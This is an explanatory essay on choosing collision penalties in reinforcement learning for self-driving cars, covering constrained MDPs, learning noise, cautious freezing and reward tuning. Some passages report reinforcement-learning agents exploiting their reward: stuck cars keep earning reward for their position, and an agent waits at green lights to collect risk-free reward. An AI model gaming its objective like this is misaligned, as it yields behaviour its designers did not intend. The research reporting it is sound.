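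Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this situation to rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent picks each move at random with equal probability, every strategy does equally well on average. Knowing the opponent's strategy therefore doesn't help a player choose one, even though only that same strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, knowing that the right penalty is 5,000 doesn't help determine how often to drive slowly.

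Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with more than one decision. A robot moves between a centre and two regions. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in the centre and a third in each region, which is the best it can do.

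Suppose a designer instead rewards the robot with 1 for each step in the centre and a fixed weight for each step in a region, with one weight per region. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the regions. If either weight is above 1, it settles permanently in one region. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy, including the right one, earns the same reward.

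In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that adding the best possible penalty to the reward solves the constrained problem. They note an exception for extreme limits. In the example trip, a limit of 0.0013 or more rules nothing out, so K = 0 gives the right answer. If the limit is zero, any penalty above 80,000 gives the right answer.

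A suitable penalty can also exist but be easy to miss. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They accept that a finer search might well find a coefficient that gives 70%. In the example trip, by contrast, no penalty singles out the half-and-half plan.

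### Why the best plan may involve chance

The general reason is a difference between ordinary and constrained decision problems. In an ordinary problem, the agent only maximises expected return. If it picks between two options at random, its expected return is a weighted average of theirs, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Some deterministic policy is therefore always among the best. This also holds for problems with many steps, provided the agent can observe everything relevant about its current situation.

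Under a risk limit, randomly mixing two speeds can be better than always driving at either one. Always driving slowly uses only half of the 0.0002 allowance, and always driving at medium speed exceeds it, but mixing the two in the right proportion uses it exactly. A fixed penalty turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one, which always has a non-random optimal policy. If the best mixture is better than every non-random policy, training with a fixed penalty cannot be relied on to find it.

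The policy may need little randomness. According to Szepesvári, a problem with finitely many situations and n limits always has a best policy that randomises in at most n of them. With one limit on collisions, a car would need to choose at random in at most one situation, such as when deciding whether to overtake on a particular stretch of road.

Even so, Szepesvári thinks that randomness is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. An operator could avoid randomness by alternating between slow and medium-speed trips. But after a crash on a medium-speed trip, the operator would still have to explain why the car was going faster than on the trip before.

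Ruling out randomness lowers the reward only from 8.5 to 8 in the example trip, but in other problems the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Szepesvári also shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Even if a designer rules out mixtures, there can be ordinary policies that no penalty makes optimal. Suppose the car could also drive at an in-between pace, with a reward of 8.4 and a collision probability of 0.0002. If the limit on collision probability is 0.0002, this is the best single policy. But it beats slow driving only when K is below 4,000 and medium driving only when K is above 6,000, so no value of K makes it the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a curved tradeoff, where every penalty leads to a policy at one end or the other. They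 add that checking for such gaps requires knowing the tradeoff near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

### Smooth tradeoffs

These gaps disappear if the tradeoff between reward and risk is smooth and each additional bit of risk adds less reward than the last. The curve of reward against collision probability then gets steadily flatter, and the agent picks the point where the slope equals the penalty K. Each slope occurs only once, so each penalty produces one collision probability, and each collision limit on the curve has exactly one matching penalty.

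A car that can choose any speed may come close to this. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, also smooths the choice, because the agent then picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(return / τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 0.5 and K = 5,000, it chooses slow and medium speed almost equally often, and its collision probability is about 0.0002. Raising K to 6,000 lowers the share of medium-speed trips to 40% and the collision probability to 0.00018. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that adding an entropy bonus and a similar term for the penalty gives the constrained problem a single solution, which is close to the original one when these terms are small.

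A smooth tradeoff still leaves the crash rate dependent on conditions. The model of the best speed, in which crashes grow with the fourth power of speed, is smooth in the required way. With the penalty held fixed, it gives these results:

| Change | Best speed | Crashes per km | Penalty that would keep crashes per km unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads ten times as dangerous | 37% lower | 58% more | 1.78 × K |
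| Car ten times as safe | 58% higher | 37% fewer | 0.56 × K |
| Time worth twice as much | 15% higher | 74% more | 2 × K |

Here the safer car crashes less often. It crashed more in the example trip because it jumped straight from slow to fast, so a designer shouldn't generally expect a safer car to crash more. But because it drives faster, a car ten times as safe has only 37% fewer crashes, rather than the 90% fewer it would have had at its old speed. On the more dangerous roads, the driver slows down enough to cancel most, but not all, of the extra danger.

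### When the crash rate should vary

If K equals the true harm a collision does to everyone it affects, and the reward equals the true value of the trip, the designer should want the crash rate to change with the traffic and the car. In the dangerous traffic, a slow trip brings 8 in benefits and 9 in expected harm, so making the trip does more harm than good. In the safer car, driving fast instead of at medium speed adds 1 in benefits and 0.9 in expected harm, so driving fast is better. Keeping the old crash rate in both cases would make people worse off overall.

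Using the same penalty everywhere also leads a fleet to take risks where they bring the most benefit. Suppose a fleet makes half its trips in ordinary traffic and half in traffic ten times as dangerous. At K = 9,000, it drives slowly in the ordinary traffic and parks in the dangerous traffic, for an average reward of 4 and 0.00005 collisions per trip. No other plan earns a higher average reward without causing more collisions.

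Now suppose the operator allows 0.00005 collisions per trip in each kind of traffic separately. Under the best plan, the fleet makes half of the ordinary-traffic trips and one in 20 of the dangerous-traffic trips, all slowly. This causes the same number of collisions, but the average reward is only 2.2. A limit of 0.00005 for the whole fleet would avoid this loss.

The argument for a fixed penalty assumes that both the reward and the penalty are accurate. If the rewards double because the trips have become more urgent, as they might for an ambulance, it makes sense to accept more risk. If they double because the company raised its fares or a programmer rescaled the reward function, the trips are worth no more to society, and the additional crashes are a mistake.

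Knox and colleagues found that designers often tune penalties until the car drives acceptably, so many penalties are not estimates of harm. A penalty chosen this way reflects a crash rate that the designer found acceptable in one simulator. When conditions change, that tuning gives no reason to expect the new crash rate to be acceptable too.

Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty relaxes the safety requirement but can look like routine tuning. Raising a stated limit from 0.0001 to 0.0003 is much harder to overlook, and anyone with enough crash data can check whether the fleet meets it. They accept that a penalty may suit the problem better when the designer only wants to discourage something and has no clear threshold.

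### Prices and quantities

Economists have a closely related debate about whether to tax or cap pollution. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Martin Weitzman, 1974) compares the two policies when the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to reduce pollution. A tax sets the price of polluting but leaves the regulator unsure how much pollution will remain, while under a cap the uncertainty is about how much firms will have to spend to meet it. The designer of a driving agent has a similar problem, because it is hard to know before training how much reward the agent must give up to prevent a crash.

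Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, states the rule that follows. A price is better when the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost, and a quantity is better when it is steeper. For driving, the marginal benefit is the harm avoided by preventing one more crash, and the marginal cost is the reward given up to prevent it. In the simplest version of the model, where both are straight lines, the average advantage of a price over a quantity is

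Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2 × c²)

Here c is how much the marginal cost rises with each crash prevented, b is how much the marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the uncertain part of the marginal cost. If Δ is negative, the quantity is better.

Suppose a fleet operator expects that preventing the 90th crash of the year will reduce reward by 9,000, and that preventing each further crash will reduce it by 100 more than the one before. Depending on conditions, all these reductions may turn out 2,000 larger or 2,000 smaller, with equal probability. The operator can set a penalty of 9,000 or require the fleet to prevent 90 crashes. The table compares these choices in two cases. In the first, preventing any crash is worth 9,000. In the second, preventing the 90th is worth 9,000, and the value falls by 300 with each further crash prevented.

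| | Crashes prevented if costs are high | Crashes prevented if costs are low | Average loss, constant harm | Average loss, steeply changing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 9,000 | 70 | 110 | 0 | 45,000 |
| Requirement to prevent 90 | 90 | 90 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Best number, constant harm | 70 | 110 | 0 | |
| Best number, steeply changing harm | 85 | 95 | | 0 |

The losses are measured against the best number of crashes for each case. If every crash does the same harm, the penalty leads to the right number of crashes, however hard crashes turn out to be to avoid. But if each additional crash does much more harm than the last, the penalty lets the number of crashes vary too widely, and the fixed requirement is better.

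For ordinary collisions, the harm per crash seems closer to constant. A broken leg is as bad for the victim whether it is the fleet's third serious crash of the year or its thirtieth. This favours a fixed penalty, as long as the operator has a reasonable estimate of the harm. The harm per crash may still rise steeply at some point, for example if a certain number of crashes would overwhelm a local hospital or lead the authorities to withdraw the fleet's licence. Losing the licence would be a loss to the company, though perhaps not to society.

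Ray and colleagues favour limits partly because they think safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The marginal benefit would then be very steep, dropping to zero at the limit. This assumption fits a robot that needs to keep a certain distance from a fragile object, because extra distance brings little benefit, but it fits collisions with people less well, because going from one serious injury in a million trips to none still prevents an injury.

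The comparison also assumes that the regulator chooses once and cannot revise the choice. A designer who can observe the crash rate and retrain the agent may be able to correct a poorly chosen penalty or limit, although crashes are so rare that noticing the error may take many trips.

### Can one reward express every goal?

The difference between penalising crashes and limiting their rate has become part of a wider argument about the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton's hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three assumptions that the field should relax. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* argues for giving agents several separate objectives.

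Szepesvári considers the hypothesis too restrictive for problems with limits on expected costs, because combining the rewards with fixed weights often fails to solve them. He still recommends working on single-reward methods, since algorithms for constrained problems can reuse them while adjusting the weights.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) represents a person's goal as preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and shows that a single reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires the person to be able to compare any two gambles, transitivity rules out circular preferences, and continuity is the axiom behind the indifference point. Independence requires that mixing A and B with the same third outcome in the same proportion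 must not reverse a preference between them. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same event before two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by a fixed factor, which serves as the discount factor for that event.

Bowling and colleagues use a small two-step problem to show that a risk limit can violate both independence and continuity. In the example trip, with a limit of 0.0002, the designer prefers always driving slowly to always driving at medium speed, because medium speed exceeds the limit. If the designer replaces half the trips in each plan with slow trips, the first plan is still all slow and earns 8, while the second is half slow and half medium, earns 8.5 and meets the limit. The designer now prefers the second plan, and this reversal violates independence.

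A crash-rate limit of 0.0003 violates continuity. Medium is best, slow is second, and fast is worst because it breaks the limit. A plan that mixes even a few fast trips with medium ones also breaks the limit and ranks below slow, but a plan with only medium trips ranks above slow. No proportion of fast trips makes the designer indifferent between the mix and slow, so the ranking jumps as it does with an infinite penalty.

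Someone who accepts the axioms could conclude that risk limits are an irrational way to state a goal. The jump at the limit is hard to defend as a description of harm, since a fleet with 0.000301 collisions per trip is barely more dangerous than one with 0.000299. A designer may still have good reasons to use a limit, such as a legal requirement or a promise to the public. These reasons concern the whole fleet's crash rate, so it makes sense that the best choice for one trip depends on how the car drives on the others.

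## How the size of the penalty affects learning

The best policy for a given penalty depends only on the reward function and the roads. Training may produce a different policy, because the agent must learn from a limited number of trips which actions bring the highest expected return. In the example trip, K = 9,000 makes slow driving the best option by 0.8, but an agent that doesn't know the collision probabilities can discover this only by driving and occasionally crashing.

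### Rare crashes make returns noisy

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain why it is hard to make accidents very rare by penalising them. They consider a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a trip with an accident returns −r. If the probability of an accident is p, accidents lower the expected return by p × r. When this product is tiny, the agent can gain more by completing a few extra manoeuvres than it loses through accidents, so reckless driving raises its expected return. To hold the accident probability to p, the designer has to make r much larger than 1/p, which means far more than a billion for a probability of one in a billion.

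A very large penalty makes returns vary enormously, and nearly all of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) comes from accidents. If an accident has probability p and penalty r, its return lies about r away from the mean, so the variance is roughly p × r². With p at one in a billion and r at 10 billion, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 316,000, although the returns of trips without accidents differ by at most 2.

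In the example, with K = 9,000, a slow trip returns 8 without a crash and −8,992 with one. One slow trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, so leaving aside other variation in reward, the variance is about 0.0001 × 9,000² = 8,100 and the standard deviation is 90. The difference in reward between slow and medium driving is only 1. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trips, so estimating the mean return to within a standard error of 0.1 takes (90 / 0.1)² = 810,000 trips. About 81 of those trips end in a crash.

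Smaller samples usually make the riskier option look better. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 slow trips with 1,000 medium ones. About two thirds of such comparisons include no crashes, and in those medium driving looks better by exactly 1. Across all comparisons, medium driving looks better about 76% of the time, even though slow driving is the better choice.

A larger penalty doesn't always slow learning, because it increases both the noise and the difference in expected penalty between a safer option and a riskier one. The next table shows how many trips the agent needs with each option before the difference in expected return is twice its standard error. The last column compares two equally safe ways of driving slowly, one of which earns 1 more, perhaps because it is smoother.

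| Penalty K | Standard deviation of a slow trip's return | Trips to tell slow from medium | Trips to notice 1 extra reward at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60 | 1.4 million | 29,000 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 200,000 | 65,000 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 49,000 | 2 million |

With a penalty of 6,000, the two speeds are almost equally good, so the agent needs many trips to tell them apart. With a penalty of 50,000, it learns to avoid medium speed much sooner, but it takes 2 million trips to find the smoother way of driving slowly. A very large penalty therefore mainly slows learning about everything other than safety.

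Policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if high returns follow them, often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, and learning only from the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns. They also point out that an agent takes 1/p trips, on average, to have its first accident. No algorithm that learns only from its own trips can avoid this wait.

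Simulators make it easier to collect examples of rare accidents. But if each of the Apple agent's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres had included one manoeuvre with a one in a billion chance of an accident, those manoeuvres would have caused only one or two accidents on average. A designer can produce more accidents by starting simulated trips in dangerous situations, but the agent must not come to treat those situations as normal.

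### Hard constraints outside the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve the problem and split the policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A non-learned planner then finds the path that best fits these Desires, subject to hard constraints that keep it on the roadway and away from where other vehicles are predicted to be at about the same moment. Because the planner is responsible for preventing accidents, the learned part no longer needs an enormous penalty.

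They tried this on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. At ten decisions per second, one merge takes about 250 steps, and the noise in a policy gradient also grows with the number of steps. They therefore arranged the decisions in a hierarchy, with the choice of lane above the choice of how to treat each vehicle, so that some parts could learn from stretches of 20 to 30 steps. The policy first imitated human drivers, then improved in simulation. They present the result as a demonstration, without comparing it to other methods, because it relied on proprietary software and data.

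This design's safety depends on accurate predictions, sensors that detect every vehicle, and at least one permitted path. If another car swerves unexpectedly, a path that met every constraint can still end in a crash. In the double merge, the planned path covered only one second, but a car at 60 km/h needs about four seconds to stop. Checking the next second therefore cannot by itself keep the car out of positions where a crash is already unavoidable. The later RSS model addresses this with a safe gap that allows for the whole braking distance.

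Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use hard constraints that account for more of the future. They first train a backup policy that steers the system into a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. In the main training, the last layer of the agent's network replaces each proposed action with the closest one that keeps this backup available. Neither the simulated vehicle nor the drone they tested broke a safety constraint in 10,000 test episodes. When they added the layer to the drone only after training, it was just as safe but followed its route 41–45% less accurately, so the agent benefits from learning with the constraint. The safety proof requires a known model of how the system moves, with no randomness. Yun and colleagues had such a model because their vehicle drove without traffic, but no such model exists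 for other drivers.

### Learning to stand still

Without hard constraints, an agent crashes often at the start of training. Suppose it crashes on one slow trip in 100. At K = 9,000, its expected return from driving is 8 − 90 = −82, while parking returns 0. Parking is the better choice at this skill level, so an agent that learns to stay parked is responding correctly to the penalty. But it gets no driving experience while parked, so it never improves enough to get the return of 7.1 that a skilled driver would.

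Knox and colleagues discuss this problem as an argument for lenient penalties, which keep the agent driving while it learns. They reply that no single lenient value does the job, because the penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the agent currently drives. In the example trip, slow driving is worth 8, so the highest penalty at which a learner will still drive is 8 divided by its collision probability:

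| Learner's collision probability on a slow trip | Penalty above which parking is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 |

With a penalty of 500, a beginner that crashes once in 100 trips would keep driving, but the fully trained agent would drive fast if the designer never raised the penalty. A penalty of 9,000 would keep the trained agent slow, but driving would become worthwhile only once the learner crashed less than about once in 1,100 trips.

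Knox and colleagues also object in principle to making the reward function lenient, because it defines the task, and the task doesn't change when the agent is unskilled. They suggest two ways to keep the true penalty and still get the agent to move. One is to start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. *MindDrive* (2025), for example, applies reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned to drive by imitation. Adding a collision penalty then improved the model's success rate by 1.4%, so the penalty did not make it stop moving.

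Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. This does not change which policy is best at the end, because the early leniency is temporary. They do not test such a schedule, and its timing could be difficult. In the example trip, if the penalty rises faster than the agent's skill, the agent learns to park. If the penalty rises too slowly, it stays below K = 1,000 for a long time. Fast driving is best in that range, so the agent learns to drive fast and later has to unlearn it.

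Randomizing the collision weights, as Sisask and colleagues and the Apple researchers did, may avoid the timing problem. Cars with low weights have a reason to keep driving even when they crash often, and their experience can help a shared network learn skills that more cautious cars also need. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* likewise varies the reward weights during training, then fixes them when the trained agent drives.

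### When early crashes make an agent too cautious

An agent can also freeze because it overestimates the danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small island on a grid. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. After some early failures, the agent assigned low values to nearly all squares, including those far from the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until it reached the 100-step limit. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent its distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

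Mani and colleagues attribute the caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences. Other researchers had proposed resetting the agent during training to remove this bias. When Mani and colleagues tried resets on the island, the agent failed far more often during training and ended up not much better at the task.

One solution is to train a second network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent receives this prediction as part of its input, and the penalties stay the same. In a driving simulator with traffic, this change raised the average success rate of one standard algorithm from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost of collisions during training by about a quarter. The success rates varied widely between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

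A strict risk limit can cause the same problem as a large penalty. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it, using an algorithm that caps the expected number of drops. As they lowered the cap, the hand dropped the pen less often but also got worse at turning it. With a cap of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand stopped moving altogether. They used a cap of 0.1 in their main experiments.

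Many designers simply pay the agent to move or penalise it for standing still:

- *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a robot that learns to walk through a maze. It loses 0.5 for touching a wall and earns 0.02 for each step at more than 5 cm per second, so 25 such steps make up for one contact. The designers kept the wall penalty moderate because a larger one stopped the robot from learning to pass through gaps, while a smaller one let it slide along the walls.
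- The robots in *X-NavDP* (2026) receive a penalty if they move less than 20 cm in six seconds. The penalty for hitting something shrinks by 10% with each further collision near the same place, so a robot that gets stuck against an obstacle doesn't build up an enormous loss.
- In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot that runs out of time gets the same penalty as one that collides, and it loses more if it stays in one place for over three steps.

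These terms also change which policy is best, and unlike a temporary schedule, they still do so at the end of training unless the designer removes them.

### Clipped rewards

A neural network learns through many small corrections, but a single crash at K = 9,000 can cause a correction hundreds of times larger than an ordinary trip does. An early remedy was reward clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed maximum size. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. The same training settings could then work for games with very different scores, but the agent could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

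Clipping would change the best policy in the example trip in a way that depends on when the car receives its reward. If the whole reward comes on arrival, rewards of 8, 9 and 10 all become 1, and a collision becomes −1. Faster driving earns nothing extra, so the car drives slowly. If the same reward comes in many small amounts along the way, clipping doesn't change those amounts but cuts the penalty from 9,000 to 1, so the car drives fast.

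Some newer work limits or rescales only certain terms. *How to Brake?* penalizes its braking agent for coming close to a collision and keeps this penalty within a fixed range so that training stays numerically stable. *Vehicle-Dynamics-Aware Motion Planning for Pothole-Hazard Mitigation* (2026) rescales its reward terms so that none dominates the updates just because its numbers are large. Dividing the terms by different numbers changes the size of the crash penalty relative to the delay penalty, unless the designer adjusts the weights to compensate.

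### Forgotten crashes

An agent that has learned to avoid crashes can later forget how. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in DQN, which learns from a store of recent experiences called a replay buffer. As the agent improves, it crashes less often, and new experiences push the old crashes out of the buffer. Without those crashes to keep them low, the network's value estimates for dangerous situations can drift upward until the agent crashes again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping every experience doesn't prevent it either, because crashes become a tiny share of the data.

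*Trial without Error* (2017) reports similar forgetting in the game Pong with a different algorithm. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. In a version where a safety system blocked these actions, the agent kept attempting them, and the attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched learning off.

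Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy they call intrinsic fear. A second network, the fear model, estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It learns from two separate stores, one of situations that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe situations, and it draws half its examples from each. The dangerous examples therefore stay in use however rare catastrophes become. During training, the agent's estimate of an action's value falls by

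λ × F

where F is the fear model's probability for the situation the action leads to, and λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the effect.

This changes the agent's objective, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous situations, the average loss is at most λ × ε per step. With λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for driving, because even a careful driver in heavy traffic is often only a few seconds from a possible collision. If ε is 0.2, the limit rises to 2 per step, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

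In their experiments, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophe permanently in simple test problems. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives. The method worked only if the fear model predicted danger early enough for the agent to escape. Training was also more stable when the researchers raised the fear factor gradually from zero, which gives some support to the penalty schedule that Knox and colleagues suggest.

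### Experiments with larger penalties

Two experiments from 2026 directly tested the effect of raising the penalty. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars. The arm had to learn where the pillars were from its rewards alone. It lost 0.2 for each step spent inside a pillar, and Hao raised this penalty to 5 and then to 10. Each agent trained with pillars of 3 cm radius and then faced thicker ones. Another group of agents kept the penalty of 0.2 but also lost reward for coming within 8 cm of a pillar.

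| Training reward | Training runs | Average closest distance to a pillar | Safe success, 3 cm | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 and a cost for coming close | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

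Increasing the collision penalty 25-fold made almost no difference. Increasing it 50-fold cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only three of the ten agents kept more than 2 cm away. The arm avoids the collision penalty whether it misses a pillar by a millimetre or a metre, and the shorter path takes less time. A larger collision penalty therefore does little to encourage the arm to leave room for pillars thicker than those it trained with. The penalty for coming close does encourage this, although it made the path about 19% longer. Hao deliberately used pillars of one thickness in training. If the thickness had varied, a collision penalty alone might also have taught the arm to keep its distance.

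In Hao's early trials, each collision ended the episode, and agents with no penalty for coming close collided every time. This was probably because a crash also ended the time penalties, which added up to at least 5 over 100 steps, far more than the default collision penalty of 0.2. So a collision penalty that is too small can also stop an agent from learning its task.

Yun and colleagues compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 for each step outside the safe area. Their simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but the safe lane extended only 1.8 metres. For each penalty, they trained ten agents and tested each one on 1,000 episodes. With a penalty of 1, only 1.8% of episodes were safe. The main reason was that the penalty was too small. At the outermost points of the path, an agent that stayed in the lane lost at least 7.6 in reward per step, so even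 a perfect learner would have left the lane and taken the penalty.

With a penalty of 1,000, every episode was safe, but the vehicle was typically 1.11 metres from the path. Agents trained with the hard-constraint layer were equally safe and only 0.53 metres away, and they matched the intended speed and direction more closely. Because these agents never left the lane, they would have scored higher under the penalty of 1,000 than the agents trained with it. The extra caution therefore came from the learning process and was not needed for safety.

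The drone had to fly a loop whose top was above a height limit. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 increased the share of safe flights from 47.3% to 99.9%, but the drone's typical position error grew from 1.00 to 1.14 metres. With the hard-constraint layer, the error was 0.59 metres and there were no violations. All the drone agents started from a policy that could already fly the loop, so they never had to learn to fly under the large penalty.

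## How designers choose the number

A designer setting a collision penalty has to consider how the best policy would drive and whether the agent can learn that policy. Most designers try a number and watch what the agent does. Others calculate the penalty from the properties of the task, assign monetary values to crashes and trips, or train one agent on many penalties and choose one afterwards.

### Trial and error

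All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues tuned their reward functions by trial and error. Each started with a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or the terms until the result was satisfactory.

Designers still work this way. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually systematic reward function for crossing intersections. It scales the terms to a common range and gives each level of priority a quarter of the weight of the level above. But the researchers tuned the number that sets the size of the collision penalty, 50, by experiment. Jaeger and colleagues kept their collision penalty down to 1 so that, early in training, the agent would not lose reward for starting to drive. They used the same penalty for running a red light.

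Trial and error catches gross mistakes. Knox and colleagues think this is why they found no published driving agent that had learned a catastrophic way to collect reward. But it shows only that the penalty is somewhere in the range that produces the desired behavior. Suppose a designer wants the car in the example trip to drive at medium speed. A penalty of 500 makes it drive fast, so the designer tries 1,500, sees the car drive at medium speed and keeps that number. A penalty of 4,500 would have produced the same speed. If the trip rewards later double, the car with a penalty of 1,500 switches to fast driving, while the car with 4,500 stays at medium speed.

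Knox and colleagues also warn that a tuned penalty may suit only the algorithm and training length the designer used to tune it. Designers probably use short training runs to compare reward functions and a longer one for the final agent. In the example trip, suppose that agents crash ten times as often after a short run as after a long one. With a penalty of 300, medium speed is best for the partly trained agent, so the designer keeps that penalty. After the long run, crashes are rarer, so the same penalty has less effect and the agent drives fast. It crashes on 0.13% of trips, more than four times as often as it would at medium speed.

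Tuning can also bias research. If a team tunes the reward function with one algorithm and then uses that function to compare several, the comparison favours the algorithm used for tuning.

When Knox and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards this way. Jaeger and colleagues have since shown by experiment how much the best reward function can depend on the training settings. They compared their own reward function with the one used in Roach, the earlier driving system, whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. They varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps used for each training update. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

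| Reward function | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 21 | 38 |

A designer comparing the two reward functions would have chosen Roach's at the smaller size but rejected it at the larger one. At the larger size, the Roach agent got stuck without driving on many routes, because a stationary car still earned reward for its position and direction. In another test, raising only the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, cut Roach's score from 22 to 2. These experiments changed the whole reward function or the training method, so they do not isolate the effect of the collision penalty.

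The agents' behaviour also depended on how long they had trained. After about 2 million steps, a Roach agent had learned to wait at green lights, because standing at the next red light earned reward without any risk of a crash. Many agents later stopped doing this, though they still slowed down when approaching a green light. A designer who watched only the early behaviour might have blamed the collision penalty.

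The collision rate a designer measures also depends on the surrounding traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by self-play, in which copies of the same agent control all the cars, and then tested it in 1,000 busy scenarios with different kinds of traffic. The agent caused a collision in 0.5% of scenarios among copies of itself, 4.0% among cars that followed a simple set of rules, and 21.2% among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. The replayed cars could not react to the agent, which probably accounts for much of the last figure. Still, a designer who tuned the penalty only in self-play would have expected far fewer collisions than the agent caused in the other kinds of traffic.

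Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for temporary rewards that help the agent learn, as long as the designer keeps them separate from the true reward function. They also accept it when the designer comes to see the task differently after watching the agent. For example, a designer might see a car pass very close to cyclists and realise that the reward function leaves out the fright this causes.

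### Calculating a penalty from the environment

Tuning would be unnecessary if a formula gave the right penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose one for tasks that end either safely or in an unsafe state such as a crash. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe end as low as possible, and they look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

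Minmax penalty = the lower of r_min and (r_min − r_max) × D / C

The result is a negative reward that the agent receives when it enters an unsafe state. Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and D is the largest expected number of steps to finish, from any starting point and under any policy that eventually finishes.

C measures how much control the agent has over its safety. For each pair of policies, the calculation finds the starting point where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. The calculation must exclude equally safe policies, because their difference of zero would make the formula useless.

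The formula is based on the most reward an agent could gain by being unsafe. Over D steps, one policy can earn at most D × (r_max − r_min) more than another. If the higher-earning policy also raises the probability of a crash by at least C, a penalty of D × (r_max − r_min) / C cancels the gain.

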